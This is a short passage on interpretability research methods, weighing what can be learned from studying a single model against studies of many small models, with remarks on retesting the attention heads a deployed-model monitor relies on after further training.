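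Studying one model well is enough for some purposes. One case can show that a mechanism is possible, or disprove the claim that all transformers work in a certain way. A developer who wants to monitor a deployed model needs to understand that model, and may learn little about it from 36 small ones trained for a study. Biderman and colleagues describe the related view in AI safety that waiting for deeper understanding is impractical when companies are already releasing models. They accept that quick fixes are often necessary, but argue that the same kinds of failure keep returning when nobody studies how training produces them.

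The argument for studying one model is sound if the conclusions apply only to that model. Even then, the developer must test whether the heads the monitor uses still matter on several kinds of prompt. They must also repeat the tests after further training, because individual heads can gain or lose a function while the model's performance stays the same.
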